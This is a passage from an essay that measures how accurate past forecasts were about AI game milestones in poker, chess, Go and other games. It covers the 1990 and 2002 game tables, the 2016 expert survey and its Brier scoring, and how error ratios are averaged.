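1. A lead of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands at 99.98% significance implies a standard error, the typical effect of luck over the whole match, of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands.
2. With that much luck, a program with a 20% chance of winning is about 3.4 big blinds per 100 hands worse than its opponents.
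3. Claudico had been about 9.2 worse, so the odds imply that the team had closed almost two thirds of the gap in 20 months.
4. At that pace, closing the rest would take about another year.

On this reading, odds of 4-to-1 against Libratus in January 2017 fit a forecast that programs would catch up around January 2018. The calculation assumes bettors were sure how strong Libratus was. If they were unsure, they could have expected a wider gap and still given Libratus a 20% chance of winning, which might add a few years to the forecast. By the same calculation, the "small edge" Brown described corresponds to roughly a 60% to 75% chance of winning.

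Jason Les, who played in both matches, was right about when a program would catch up but wrong about the score. A few weeks after beating Claudico, he told Pempus (2015), in *Jason Les*, that an unbeatable program could well arrive in "the next year or two". He also expected a rematch in two years to be extremely close. After the rematch, he told Communications of the ACM that he had thought it would be "a lot closer".

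### Who gave a date?

Several other people made forecasts just after the Claudico match. Michael Bowling, whose group at the University of Alberta built rival programs, said it would take "one to three years" for a computer to beat the top players (Crowe 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). It took 20 months. Bowling had some influence over the result, since his group's DeepStack beat professionals at about the same time as Libratus did. However, the players in the casino match thought DeepStack had faced weaker opposition.

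Sandholm expected a program to surpass the best professionals within five years, according to *Poker Pros School Computer on No-Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015). He was right, and it happened more than three years before his deadline, but like Simon he had given only a latest date. Spice and Watts suggested that the program might need "only another year", based on Les's remark about how much it had improved in eight months. It took about eight months longer than they suggested.

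All these forecasts came less than two years before the milestone, when forecasting it was relatively easy. Earlier ones would be a better test, but there are very few. The clearest is in *Cards Sharks to Battle Computer at Poker* (Crenson, 2007), an Associated Press article that said people expected computers to "surpass even the best human poker players within a decade". Crenson didn't say who expected this.

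The article previewed a match of two-player limit poker between Polaris, a University of Alberta program, and the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. Polaris drew the first session and won the second. That night, Laak said he would bet on the program "against any human in the world", according to Card Player's *Man Versus Machine* (2007). The next day, he and Eslami won both remaining sessions and the match.

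Laak also thought the Alberta team had solved about 10% of two-player limit poker and would solve the rest in the next few years. *Solving* a game here means calculating a strategy so close to perfect that no opponent can beat it in the long run. The team solved the game in January 2015, seven and a half years after his forecast, so he was probably too early, depending on how many years he meant by "a few".

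Others declined to give a date. In 1998 Jonathan Schaeffer, who led Alberta's games research, said he would "love to say" that his program would be playing some of the world's best players within a year, "but that remains to be seen" (Peterson 1998, *Playing Your Cards Right*). According to a later account in *Card Player*, Laak predicted in 2005 that machines would eventually surpass the best humans.

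The most pessimistic forecast came in the 1990s from the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer. They could solve games with tens of thousands of positions, but thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve "full-scale poker". Libratus later beat professionals without solving the game, so its win doesn't show that their forecast was wrong. The Alberta team did solve a version of poker in 2015, but it was much smaller than no-limit.

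IEEE Spectrum's *Poker-Playing AIs Today, Skynet Tomorrow*, published in early 2015, is the closest poker parallel to the story about Go. It called the Alberta result a first step on "a potentially long road" to beating champions at harder versions of poker. Libratus won about two years later. But "potentially long" doesn't specify a date, and the phrase is the magazine's own, so it isn't evidence of what poker researchers expected.

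Before 2015, no named poker researcher or player appears to have published a date for a program to beat the best players at no-limit. If so, nobody can say whether such forecasts were mostly too early or too late. Bowling explained his own uncertainty by saying "we just didn't know how close we were". No program had played a match against top no-limit professionals before Claudico, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

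### Which game counts as poker?

Whether Crenson's "within a decade" proved correct also depends heavily on the version of poker. People might reasonably read the phrase as "by July 2017 at the latest" or as a rough guess of ten years.

| Milestone | When a program reached it | "Within ten years" of July 2007 | "About ten years" from July 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit | July 2008 (Polaris) | Right | 9 years too late |
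| Two-player no-limit | January 2017 (Libratus) | Right | 6 months too late |
| Six-player no-limit | 2019 (Pluribus) | About 2 years too early | About 2 years too early |
| Full tournament | No agreed date | Too early | Too early |

The date for limit poker is open to argument. Polaris beat a team of professionals in Las Vegas in July 2008 with three wins, two losses and a draw. In *U of A computer wins poker competition*, Ho quotes Bowling calling this a "crossing point" at which programs had become the equal of the best humans. But Bowling told Johnson (2008), in *AI Beats Human Poker Champions*, that it would take several rematches over the next year or so to convince everyone. Another possible date is January 2015, when the Alberta team achieved a more decisive result by solving the game.

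Libratus and DeepStack were designed to approximate a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average, whatever the opponent does. Six-player poker raised a new problem because this guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players.

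Bowling ran an experiment with three poker programs. Two used his group's closest approximation to perfect play, and the third raised recklessly. The reckless program lost a little, while one of the other two won a lot and the other lost heavily. Bloomberg News' *A Computer Just Beat Poker Pros Achieving a Major AI Milestone* describes the experiment and says there was "no clear path" from Libratus and DeepStack to a program that could confidently beat a group of flawed humans.

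Brown was much more optimistic. In the February 2017 interview, he said that with minor improvements to Libratus, a program could beat humans at six-player poker "within two years". He thought the techniques already worked well with more players, and that the difficulty was measuring who was better, because opponents might gang up on the program, even unintentionally. Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 (PokerSkill's *Why Poker AI Is Hard* gives the same date), so Brown was either right or less than a year too early. None of the other forecasts gives a date for the six-player game.

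A tournament is different again, because players who lose all their chips are out and chip counts keep changing. A 2016 survey used winning the World Series of Poker as its milestone, which is a poor match for anything Libratus did. A single tournament also involves so much luck that a program could win without being the best player, and even the best player could lose most of the tournaments it entered.

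Luck in poker can make it hard to tell when programs overtake people, even if everyone agrees on which game counts. After the Claudico match, Sandholm warned that as programs approached the best humans, telling them apart would take more and more hands. A program might overtake people, he said, "and we won't be able to tell". In January 2017, Libratus was far enough ahead for 120,000 hands to show it was better. A program only slightly better than the professionals would have needed a much longer match, and 80,000 hands had already been close to the limit of what humans could play in two weeks.

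## How accurate were game forecasts that were collected in advance?

Many of the old Go and poker forecasts are known only because somebody remembered them. A *forecast collected in advance* is part of a set recorded together before the outcomes were known, so nobody could have selected it because it turned out to be wrong. Its wording and date were also recorded, so the forecaster can't later remember them as better than they were.

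The 1989 chess survey in Edmonton collected forecasts in advance, but for only one game. Two other sets of forecasts cover many more. In 1990, three researchers in the Netherlands predicted how well programs would play fifteen games in 2000, and one of them later helped make a similar table for 2010. In 2016, a survey asked machine learning researchers for forecasts on 32 tasks, eight of them involving games. Measuring accuracy also requires someone to decide whether each forecast came true, which turned out to be the hardest part for the 2016 survey.

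### Fifteen games in the year 2000

The 1990 forecasters were Victor Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, reprinted their table and said what he would change after four years. They had put each game in one of five categories:

- *Solved*: researchers have worked out a strategy that guarantees the best possible result
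- *Over champion*: programs are significantly stronger than the human world champion
- *World champion*: programs are about as strong as the champion
- *Grand master*: programs beat most human players
- *Amateur*: programs are weaker than that

| Game | Forecast for 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Connect-four | Solved | Already solved in 1988 |
| Qubic (three-dimensional noughts and crosses) | Solved | Already solved in 1980 |
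| Nine men's morris | Solved | Right |
| Go-moku (five in a row) | Solved | Right |
| Awari (an African counting game) | Solved | Two years too early |
| Checkers | Over champion | Right |
| Othello | Over champion | Right |
| Scrabble | Over champion | Right |
| Backgammon | Over champion | Too early: about equal to the champion |
| Renju (professional five in a row) | Over champion | Unclear |
| Chess | World champion | Right |
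| Draughts (on a 10×10 board) | World champion | Unclear |
| Chinese chess | Grand master | Unclear |
| Bridge | Grand master | Too early |
| Go | Amateur | Right |

The first two, connect-four and qubic, shouldn't count as forecasts. Allis himself had already solved connect-four, and the three forecasters hadn't heard that someone had solved qubic ten years earlier. Of the other thirteen forecasts, seven were right, three were too early and three are hard to score. That is a good record for forecasts made ten years ahead, although the categories are broad.

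The results for checkers, Othello, Scrabble and backgammon come from a 2001 review by Schaeffer, who judged that programs were better than the best humans at the first three and about as good as the world champion at backgammon. The clearest result was in Othello, where the program Logistello beat the reigning world champion 6–0 in 1997, according to Hsu's *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (2015).

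The forecasters had some influence over the outcomes. Allis and van den Herik predicted that go-moku would be solved, and within three years they and a third colleague had solved it. Two other researchers did not solve awari until 2002, when they used 144 processors to calculate the best move in all 889 billion positions that can arise. Allis had correctly written in 1994 that existing techniques would be enough.

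The forecast for bridge was the least accurate. By 1994, Allis thought it looked "somewhat optimistic" and would have preferred a lower category. The best programs still played at amateur level, partly because they couldn't interpret what their opponents' bids revealed about their cards. David Levy had been far more optimistic. According to Allis, he predicted in 1989 that existing technology was enough for a brute-force bridge program of world-champion strength. That same year he gave 2014 as his date for chess, so he wasn't pessimistic about every game.

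Renju is hard to score because its forecast, "over champion", was a compromise between two versions of the game. Allis explained that he would put the version without opening restrictions under "solved" and the professional version, whose opening rules cancel the first player's advantage, under "grand master". Hsu reports that two researchers solved renju in 2000, but solving the simpler version is weak evidence of how a program would do against professionals. Neither draughts nor Chinese chess had a result as clear as Deep Blue's by 2000.

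The chess forecast was right, since Deep Blue was about as strong as Kasparov in 1997. Yet Allis had become less confident by 1994. He called the defeat of the best human players "seemingly inevitable" but said it was unclear whether it would happen within ten years; it happened in three. Robert Hyatt had similarly lost confidence a year before Allis.

The Go forecast was also right. In 1994, Allis wrote that any dan rating by 2000, even an amateur one, would exceed his expectations. The strongest programs were then at about 8 to 10 kyu, the level of weak club players. Kyu ranks are below dan ranks, and a lower kyu number is better. Hsu puts programs at 1 to 4 kyu in 2008, so they stayed below dan level for well over a decade. Allis also predicted that humans would remain superior at Go for "at least the coming decade, if not for much longer", and they did for another 22 years. This was an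 excellent forecast, though people now remember the phrase "at least a decade" as a mistake.

### The table for 2010

Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) made the second set of predictions, which Hsu reproduces:

| Forecast for 2010 | Games |
|---|---|
| Solved | Awari, checkers, Othello |
| Over champion | Chess, draughts, Scrabble, backgammon, Lines of Action |
| World champion | Go on a 9×9 board, Chinese chess, Hex, Amazons |
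| Grand master | Bridge, shogi (Japanese chess) |
| Amateur | Go on the full board |

Forecasts that a game will be solved have the outcomes least open to dispute. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, dates the solution of awari to 2002 and that of checkers to 2007, so two of the three predictions were right. Othello was not solved until 2023, 13 years later than forecast.

Othello is a much bigger problem than checkers. Hsu estimates that it has about 10^28 positions, ten million times as many as checkers. Checkers players also gradually capture each other's pieces, so researchers could work out every position with ten pieces or fewer and then search forward from the start until they reached one. An Othello board fills up instead. The researcher who solved it, Takizawa, used a different method:

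1. He had a strong program estimate the value of every position with 50 empty squares.
2. He chose 2,587 of these positions that would together prove the game a draw if each estimate was confirmed.
3. He searched forward from them to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares.
4. He used an existing Othello program on three supercomputers to solve those.

The 2010 forecasts for chess and shogi were clearly right. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik at chess in 2006, and a shogi program beat a women's professional in 2010 and a former holder of a main title soon afterwards. Hsu rates Chinese chess programs at professional 7-dan level from 2007 but describes the challenge as "still in progress", so the forecast that they would equal the world champion was probably a little too early. The bridge forecast was the same as in the first table, but for a date ten years later.

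Some of the remaining games, such as Amazons and Lines of Action, are harder to judge because they have no human champion of Kasparov's standing whose defeat would settle the matter. Hsu graded the table in October 2010, just after that year's Computer Olympiad, a tournament for programs, and called the verdicts his "personal opinion".

The second table again put full-board Go in the amateur category, and this was still correct. Hsu puts the best programs at amateur 1 dan in 2010, while the KGS server ranked Zen at 3 dan. Neither table underestimated Go programs, but the amateur category was so broad that programs could improve by eight to ten ranks between 1994 and 2010 without leaving it. The tables also gave no date for a win over the best players, so they don't show whether AlphaGo would have surprised their authors in 2016.

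### What did the 2016 survey ask?

The second kind of evidence comes from researchers who mostly didn't work on games. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to every researcher who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. They answered in May and June 2016, within months of AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, and that win may have made other games look easier.

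Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. Some respondents estimated how many years it would be until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as *feasible* if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to.

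The eight game tasks were:

- **Poker:** play well enough to win the World Series of Poker.
- **Angry Birds:** play new levels of this game, in which players knock down towers with a catapult, better than the best humans.
- **StarCraft:** beat the best players of StarCraft II, a fast war game, at least half the time, given a video of the screen.
- **Quick Atari:** beat human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.
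- **All Atari:** beat professional game testers at every Atari game, without knowledge specific to any of them.
- **Explanation:** explain a program's moves, in any computer game it plays well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman".
- **Unfamiliar game:** play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice, after less than ten minutes of play.
- **Go:** beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. The survey estimated this at 50,000 for Lee Sedol and a hundred million for AlphaGo.

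| Task | 50% date, all answers combined | Median among those asked for a date | Publicly achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2020 | 2019 | Yes, in effect, in 2019 |
| Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
| StarCraft | 2022 | 2021 | Nearly, in 2019 |
| Quick Atari | 2023 | 2021 | Not by 2023 |
| All Atari | 2025 | 2026 | Depends on "all" |
| Explanation | 2026 | 2026 | Yes, by 2023 |
| Unfamiliar game | 2028 | 2026 | Not by 2023 |
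| Go with human-like practice | 2034 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

The two date columns summarise the same survey in different ways. For the first, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves from both versions of the question, and found where the average reached 50%. The second is the median answer among the people who were asked for dates. The choice makes little difference for poker, but for Go a writer could accurately report that the experts expected the milestone in either 2034 or 2024.

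### Which game tasks became feasible?

The poker forecast is the easiest to score. The program Pluribus beat professional players three years after the survey. No program has won the World Series of Poker, but the task was only to play well enough to win it. That may be easier than it sounds, since an amateur won the main event in 2003.

The StarCraft forecast is harder to score. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019 but did not beat the very best. The paper also describes AlphaStar as using video input, but it received data about the units in view directly from the game, so it didn't meet that condition either. However, DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act so that it wouldn't win just by clicking faster than a human, and the survey task included no such limit. A leading lab could probably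 have removed the limit and added image recognition within a year. If so, the task was feasible by 2022, although nobody demonstrated it.

Angry Birds looks like the survey's most confident mistake about games. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that it would be feasible by 2022. Programs compete at it every year, but the leading labs don't seem to have made a serious attempt. It would be surprising if they couldn't do it by now, after beating people at much harder games. Until one of them seriously tries, nobody can tell whether the experts misjudged the game's difficulty or only how much interest it would attract.

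Whether the forecast for all Atari games was accurate depends on which games count. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human benchmark on each of the 57 games in the standard test set, but Atari made or licensed many others. If the standard set is enough, the program arrived about five years before the date forecast in the survey. If not, the ten years ended in mid-2026 without a clear test.

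Researchers who study fast learning on Atari games usually give a program about two hours of play, so their results don't show whether it could do the quick version of the task, which allows only 20 minutes. The unfamiliar-game task also lacks a matching test. In November 2025, Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent that could follow instructions in some 3D games it hadn't trained on. This is relevant, but following instructions in a few chosen games is easier than matching novices within ten minutes at randomly chosen games, including difficult ones.

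The Go task has probably gone untried because nobody needs it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned without any human games, but it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol only after playing 4.9 million games against itself, about a hundred times as many as Lee had played. Programs can easily play millions of games, so there is little reason to limit one to 50,000. The combined forecast of 2034 is still unresolved, while the median of 2024 has passed.

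AI did better than expected only on the explanation task. Chatbots can now give fluent reasons for a move in almost any well-known game. These may not be the real reasons why the program made the move, but the task as defined in the survey required only an explanation that feels complete to a layman.

### How well did the survey score?

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked all 32 tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A task counted as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, so he compared the experts' forecasts for the first five and a half years with what had been publicly done by 2023. The experts had expected about 9 tasks to become feasible within that period, and he judged that 10 had. He acknowledged that some of his verdicts were subjective and gave a range of 7 to 15.

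He also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. Two days later, he reversed two verdicts, changing StarCraft to not achieved and explanation to achieved. The total stayed at 10, but the score worsened to 0.21.

To find out whether the experts had been too early or too late, he moved all their dates and scored them again:

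| Dates used | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As forecast | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The original dates scored best both times, so moving them all earlier or later would have made these forecasts worse, at least up to 2023. Scott Alexander, who was working on a similar review, also found the experts well calibrated, although he disagreed with several individual verdicts.

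The score is weaker evidence that the experts knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance, which is 9 in 32, would have scored 0.22. Levermore tested this by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks once and got 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The experts therefore knew something about which tasks were easier, but this improved their score only a little beyond what they gained from getting the total about right.

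He also concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected at text and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics. The evidence on games is thin. Respondents gave dates for only a few probabilities, and his method rounds each forecast down to the nearest of these. Of the seven tasks that involve *playing* a game, this puts one (poker) at 90%, three at 50% and three at 10%. That makes about 2.7 expected successes, and he counted one.

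The shortfall comes mostly from Angry Birds, StarCraft and quick Atari, the three tasks given a 50% chance. Even if those probabilities were right, all three would fail one time in eight, assuming they were independent. A task counts as failed here if no lab had publicly done it, though at least one of the three was probably within a lab's reach.

Those seven forecasts have a Brier score of 0.11, much better than the survey as a whole, despite the shortfall. The score is partly due to lucky rounding. The respondents' 90% date for Angry Birds fell half a year after the cutoff, so the method rounded their forecast to 50%. Treating it as 90% would worsen the score to 0.19.

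The survey's ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026, but they depend heavily on how the question was asked. Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent considered 28 of the 32 tasks more likely than not to be feasible within ten years when asked for dates, but only 16 when asked for probabilities. If 22 tasks had become feasible by 2026, the date forecasts would look too optimistic and the probability forecasts too pessimistic. Both versions of the question produced the same forecast for all Atari games, but people asked for probabilities were more doubtful about explanation and unfamiliar games.

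A check in 2023 also couldn't reveal forecasts that were far too late. The survey's combined date for AI routinely producing and proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals was 2059. That forecast implied a low probability for the first few years, so it scored almost perfectly in 2023. AI has since proved famous open problems, including the one that Todd counted in September 2026. The forecast now looks decades too late, although a few famous proofs aren't enough to meet the full definition. None of the game forecasts looks as late as this, partly because the respondents expected AI to do most of those tasks within ten years.

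Later surveys give some reason to doubt that the experts succeeded through skill. The 2022 survey repeated many of the tasks, and Alexander found that respondents still expected several of them to take about five years. ChatGPT achieved some of these within months, and at least one had clearly been achieved before the survey began. He suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky. The wording of the question may be partly to blame for the 2022 errors, since asking how many years a task will take suggests that it hasn't been achieved yet, but respondents who knew that it had could have answered zero.

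### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

Miles Brundage, who had criticised the story about experts and Go, published his own forecasts in January 2017 and graded them a year later. He gave each forecast a probability, so even this small set provides more information than a list of right and wrong predictions would.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No human beats the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo, or something close to it, in a five-game match | 90% | True |
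| Deep learning makes progress at StarCraft | 60% | False, barely |
| Programs learn Atari games more efficiently | 70% | True |
| A program beats a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018 | 50% | True, on the date of play |

For the first StarCraft forecast to count as true, Brundage had required a program using deep learning to finish in the top three of an annual tournament. The best such program came fourth. He noted that deep learning had done well on parts of the game and that a looser reading would have let him count the forecast as true, but he kept to his original criterion. He was less certain about the Atari result because the published figures were hard to compare, and he only leaned towards "true".

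He left the last forecast open because its date hadn't arrived. AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018, but DeepMind didn't announce the wins until the following month. On December 31, anyone outside the company would have marked the forecast as false.

The four forecasts have a Brier score of 0.18, or 0.23 without the easy one about AlphaGo. Four forecasts are too few to show much about Brundage's skill. The verdicts can also depend on narrow margins. One more place in a tournament would have improved the score for all four to 0.13.

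## What does a fair count of game forecasts show?

The surveys and tables collected in advance don't include most of the forecasts that people quote. Nobody is known to have polled Go programmers in 2014, or chess programmers in 1957. Only scattered forecasts survive from those years, and anyone can get the average they want by choosing among them. The obvious safeguard is to set a rule for inclusion first and then count every forecast that meets it.

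### Which forecasts should count?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, faced this problem with forecasts of human-level AI. Two researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median when a source reported several experts. When the wording was ambiguous, as with "within thirty years", which could mean a range or a final date, he read extracts from the papers and made a judgement. He published the data and encouraged readers to make their own estimates.

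A rule for games can be stricter, because the milestones have dates. This one would work:

1. The forecaster is named, and had worked on AI or game programs or knew the game at a professional level. Other people's forecasts go in a separate count.
2. A record of the forecast exists from the time, so nobody has to rely on memory.
3. The forecast gives a date, or "never", for a program beating the best human players at one game.
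4. A range counts as its midpoint. "Within ten years" counts as ten years, but is right if the program wins sooner. "At least ten years" is right if it wins later.
5. "Never" counts as too late and has no error ratio.
6. Each person counts once per game, with their first forecast. A survey counts once, as its median.
7. The forecast came at least a year before the milestone.

Some well-known forecasts don't qualify for a fair count. Levy's forecast of 2035 for Go is known only from his own later account, and Bowling gave his forecast of five years for Go in a conversation that Brundage reported afterwards. Excluding both removes one forecast that was far too late and one that was right. Hearn's Go forecast doesn't qualify because he gave several numbers, from 32 years down to ten, and quoting the first makes him look much less accurate than quoting the last.

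Each of a forecaster's claims also has to be scored separately. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Boys Who Cried AI nevertheless lists this as a failed prediction, in an entry headed AGIRecord. The stated reason is that Kurzweil had "packaged" it with claims about speech recognition and phone translation that didn't come true on time. Those claims should have their own entries, and the chess forecast should be counted as correct.

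Repeat forecasts need a limit because some people forecast constantly. Steven Edwards, a poster in the 1993 chess thread that Phelps and Whitley took part in, had bet $50 in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. He won about a year early. Instead of collecting, he went double or nothing on a program reaching world-champion level by the end of 1995, and presumably lost it all. The two bets were on different questions, and only the second concerns the milestone. Robert Hyatt answered the same question twice, with 2000 in the 1989 survey and 2010–2020 in the thread, so including both answers would count him twice.

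Second answers from the same people are still useful for studying whether people change their dates as evidence comes in. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes asking 49 people from the 2016 survey again three years later. The researchers believed nobody had done this for AI forecasts before.

The rule leaves out forecasts that give a probability for a fixed date, such as the crowd's 65% for AlphaGo. The Brier score suits those better, provided the forecaster scores everything. Brundage scored all his forecasts for 2017, including those unrelated to games, and got 0.22, which he called "slightly better than chance but not great". He did best when he knew the subject well or could extrapolate from numbers, and worse when he relied on a few bullish experts.

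Even a reviewer with a good rule still has to decide where to look for forecasts. One reviewer took names from Wikipedia's list of futurists so that their track records couldn't influence the selection. All of them had poor records. The reviewer wanted some good forecasters for comparison and had to pick those from memory, so their track records could influence the selection after all. Grading is also hard to standardise. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia, but the reviewer graded the same list and got 7%.

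### The error ratio

Errors in years are hard to compare across forecasts of different lengths. Missing by three years is poor for a forecast that looked four years ahead and excellent for one that looked forty years ahead. The *error ratio* allows for this:

error ratio = years the milestone actually took / years forecast

A ratio of 2 means the milestone took twice as long as forecast, so the forecast was too early. A ratio of 0.5 means it took half as long, so the forecast was too late.

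Ratios need a special kind of average. Suppose one person forecasts ten years and the milestone takes forty, while another forecasts forty and it takes ten. Their ratios are 4 and 0.25. They made equal and opposite mistakes, but the ordinary average of the two numbers is 2.1, which makes them look too early as a pair. The problem is that all the too-late ratios are squeezed between 0 and 1, while the too-early ones can be any size. Taking logarithms puts the two mistakes at equal distances on either side of zero. The result is the *geometric mean*:

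exp[(ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln rₙ) / n]

For 4 and 0.25 it is exactly 1.

Here are the ratios for eight of the forecasts, counting in months where the month is known and otherwise subtracting one calendar year from the other:

| Made in | Forecaster | Game | Years forecast | Years taken | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Chess | 10 | 39.5 | 4.0 |
| 1981 | Ken Thompson | Chess | 27.5 | 15.5 | 0.56 |
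| 1989 | Hans Berliner | Chess | 3 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| 1989 | Edmonton survey, median | Chess | 11 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt | Chess | 22 | 4.2 | 0.19 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Go | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Go | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | Go | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

These eight illustrate the method but are not a representative sample. Two of them don't meet the rule, because Hyatt had already answered the survey and Bostrom is a philosopher who hadn't worked on Go programs. The ratios also depend on small choices. The three-year figure for Berliner comes from Rocks, but another columnist reported four years, which would make his ratio 2.1. Boys Who Cried AI's AGIRecord entry for Simon and Newell counts from publication in 1958 instead of the talk in 1957, which lowers their ratio to 3.9.

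The eight ratios of actual to forecast wait have a geometric mean of 0.67, so the milestones took about two thirds as long as forecast. On this average, the forecasts were too late. The ratios' arithmetic mean is 1.2, which suggests the forecasts were too early. Averaging the inverted ratios suggests the forecast waits were two and a half times too long. Someone who didn't say which average they used could support either conclusion.

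The spread matters more than the average. The logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.2, or a factor of about 3.3 in either direction. If a milestone is forecast to take ten years and the error is typical of these eight forecasts, the average implies a wait of 6.7 years, with a one-standard-deviation range of 2 to 22 years.

### How easily the average moves

| What changes | Average error ratio |
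|---|---|
| Nothing: all eight forecasts | 0.67 |
| Leave out Coulom and Bostrom | 1.0 |
| Leave out Simon and Newell, and Berliner | 0.40 |
| Leave out Hyatt and Bostrom, who fail the rule | 1.0 |
| Treat "within ten years" as a range from zero to ten | 0.80 |
| Use later dates for the milestones | 1.15 |

Someone who thinks experts are too optimistic about AI could drop two Go forecasts, perhaps on the grounds that "ten years" was only a figure of speech, and the average forecast would no longer be too late. Dropping two chess forecasts as publicity would support the opposite view, because the average forecast would then be two and a half times too long. Both exclusions are quite reasonable, so anyone who chooses between them after seeing the numbers can defend the result they prefer.

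Reading "within ten years" as a range changes the results for Simon and Newell and for Berliner. If Simon meant that the win could come at any time in the ten years, the midpoint is five years and his ratio doubles to almost 8. Armstrong had to make the same decision about "within thirty years". Reading the phrase as a final date is more generous to the forecaster and closer to its literal meaning.

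The last row of the table uses the same eight forecasts but changes the dates for the chess and Go milestones. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, Deep Blue's win in 1997 didn't mean that it had a higher rating than Kasparov, and the highest machine rating passed the highest human one only in 2006. For Go, AI Impacts prefers 2017 to 2016. With those two dates, the forecasts are slightly too early on average instead of too late.

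People were already arguing about the chess date in 1997, when someone on a mailing list suggested that Simon and Newell's prediction had arguably come true that year. Crocker (1997) replied that it would take "another few years". He thought Deep Blue would probably have gone out in the preliminary rounds of the world championship, because its makers had tuned it to beat one man. His objection is fair when applied to Simon and Newell, who predicted that a computer would become champion, but not to Kurzweil, who predicted only that a computer would *defeat* the champion. Ideally each forecast would be scored against its own wording, but most forecasters didn't choose their words with this distinction in mind.

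### Why late forecasts look pessimistic

A forecast made two years before a milestone can be at most two years too early, but it can be too late by any number of years. So forecasts collected shortly before a win will tend to look pessimistic even if the forecasters aren't generally pessimistic.

Nobody in the 1993 chess thread could have been more than about four years too early, because Kasparov lost to Deep Blue a little over four years later. Counting Edwards's bet, eight people predicted when a program would reach the champion's level or win a match. Three were too early, by between one and three years. Four were too late, by 6, 11, about 18 and 23 years, and the eighth said "never". The seven dates were about seven and a half years too late on average, even though three of them were too early.

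Ratios reduce this problem, because a forecast of a win within a month could have had a ratio of 50. But people rarely make such bold forecasts and often say "ten years", so the lopsidedness remains in practice. The seven dated forecasts in the thread have an average ratio of about 0.6.

Ratios also exaggerate the error in forecasts made shortly before the event. After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Jonathan Schaeffer told Scientific American that this was "not yet a Deep Blue moment". He said Deep Blue had started regularly beating grandmasters in 1989 and took another eight years to beat the world champion. But he thought it quite possible that AlphaGo could beat the top players "within a year or two". It did so in under two months. Taking the midpoint of his range, Schaeffer's ratio is 0.09, worse than Coulom's 0.2, although he was wrong by about 16 months and Coulom by eight years. The rule requires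 a gap of at least a year between forecast and event so that forecasters like Schaeffer are not penalized for when they spoke.

"Ten years" is such a common answer that the effect of timing is easy to see:

| Made in | Who said ten years | Game | Years taken | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Chess | 39.5 | 4.0 |
| 1978 | Computer chess experts | Chess | 19 | 1.9 |
| 1982 | Michael Valvo | Chess | 15 | 1.5 |
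| 1989 | John McCarthy | Chess | 8 | 0.8 |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | Go | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2009 | Bob Hearn, by intuition | Go | 7 | 0.7 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Go | 2 | 0.2 |

The 1978 entry comes from *Computer Chess: Past to Present*, where Alex López-Ortiz writes that after earlier ten-year forecasts had failed, experts again forecast a computer champion within ten years. Valvo, an International Master, was directing a computer championship when he gave his answer. Hsu, who designed Deep Blue, was nearly right about Go, but he doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part in beating the best players, and AlphaGo relied on them.

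These forecasters had quite different evidence, and McCarthy's in 1989 was much better than Simon's in 1957. But the table would look the same if they had all been guessing, because when everyone answers ten years, the ratio depends only on how many years remained until the milestone.

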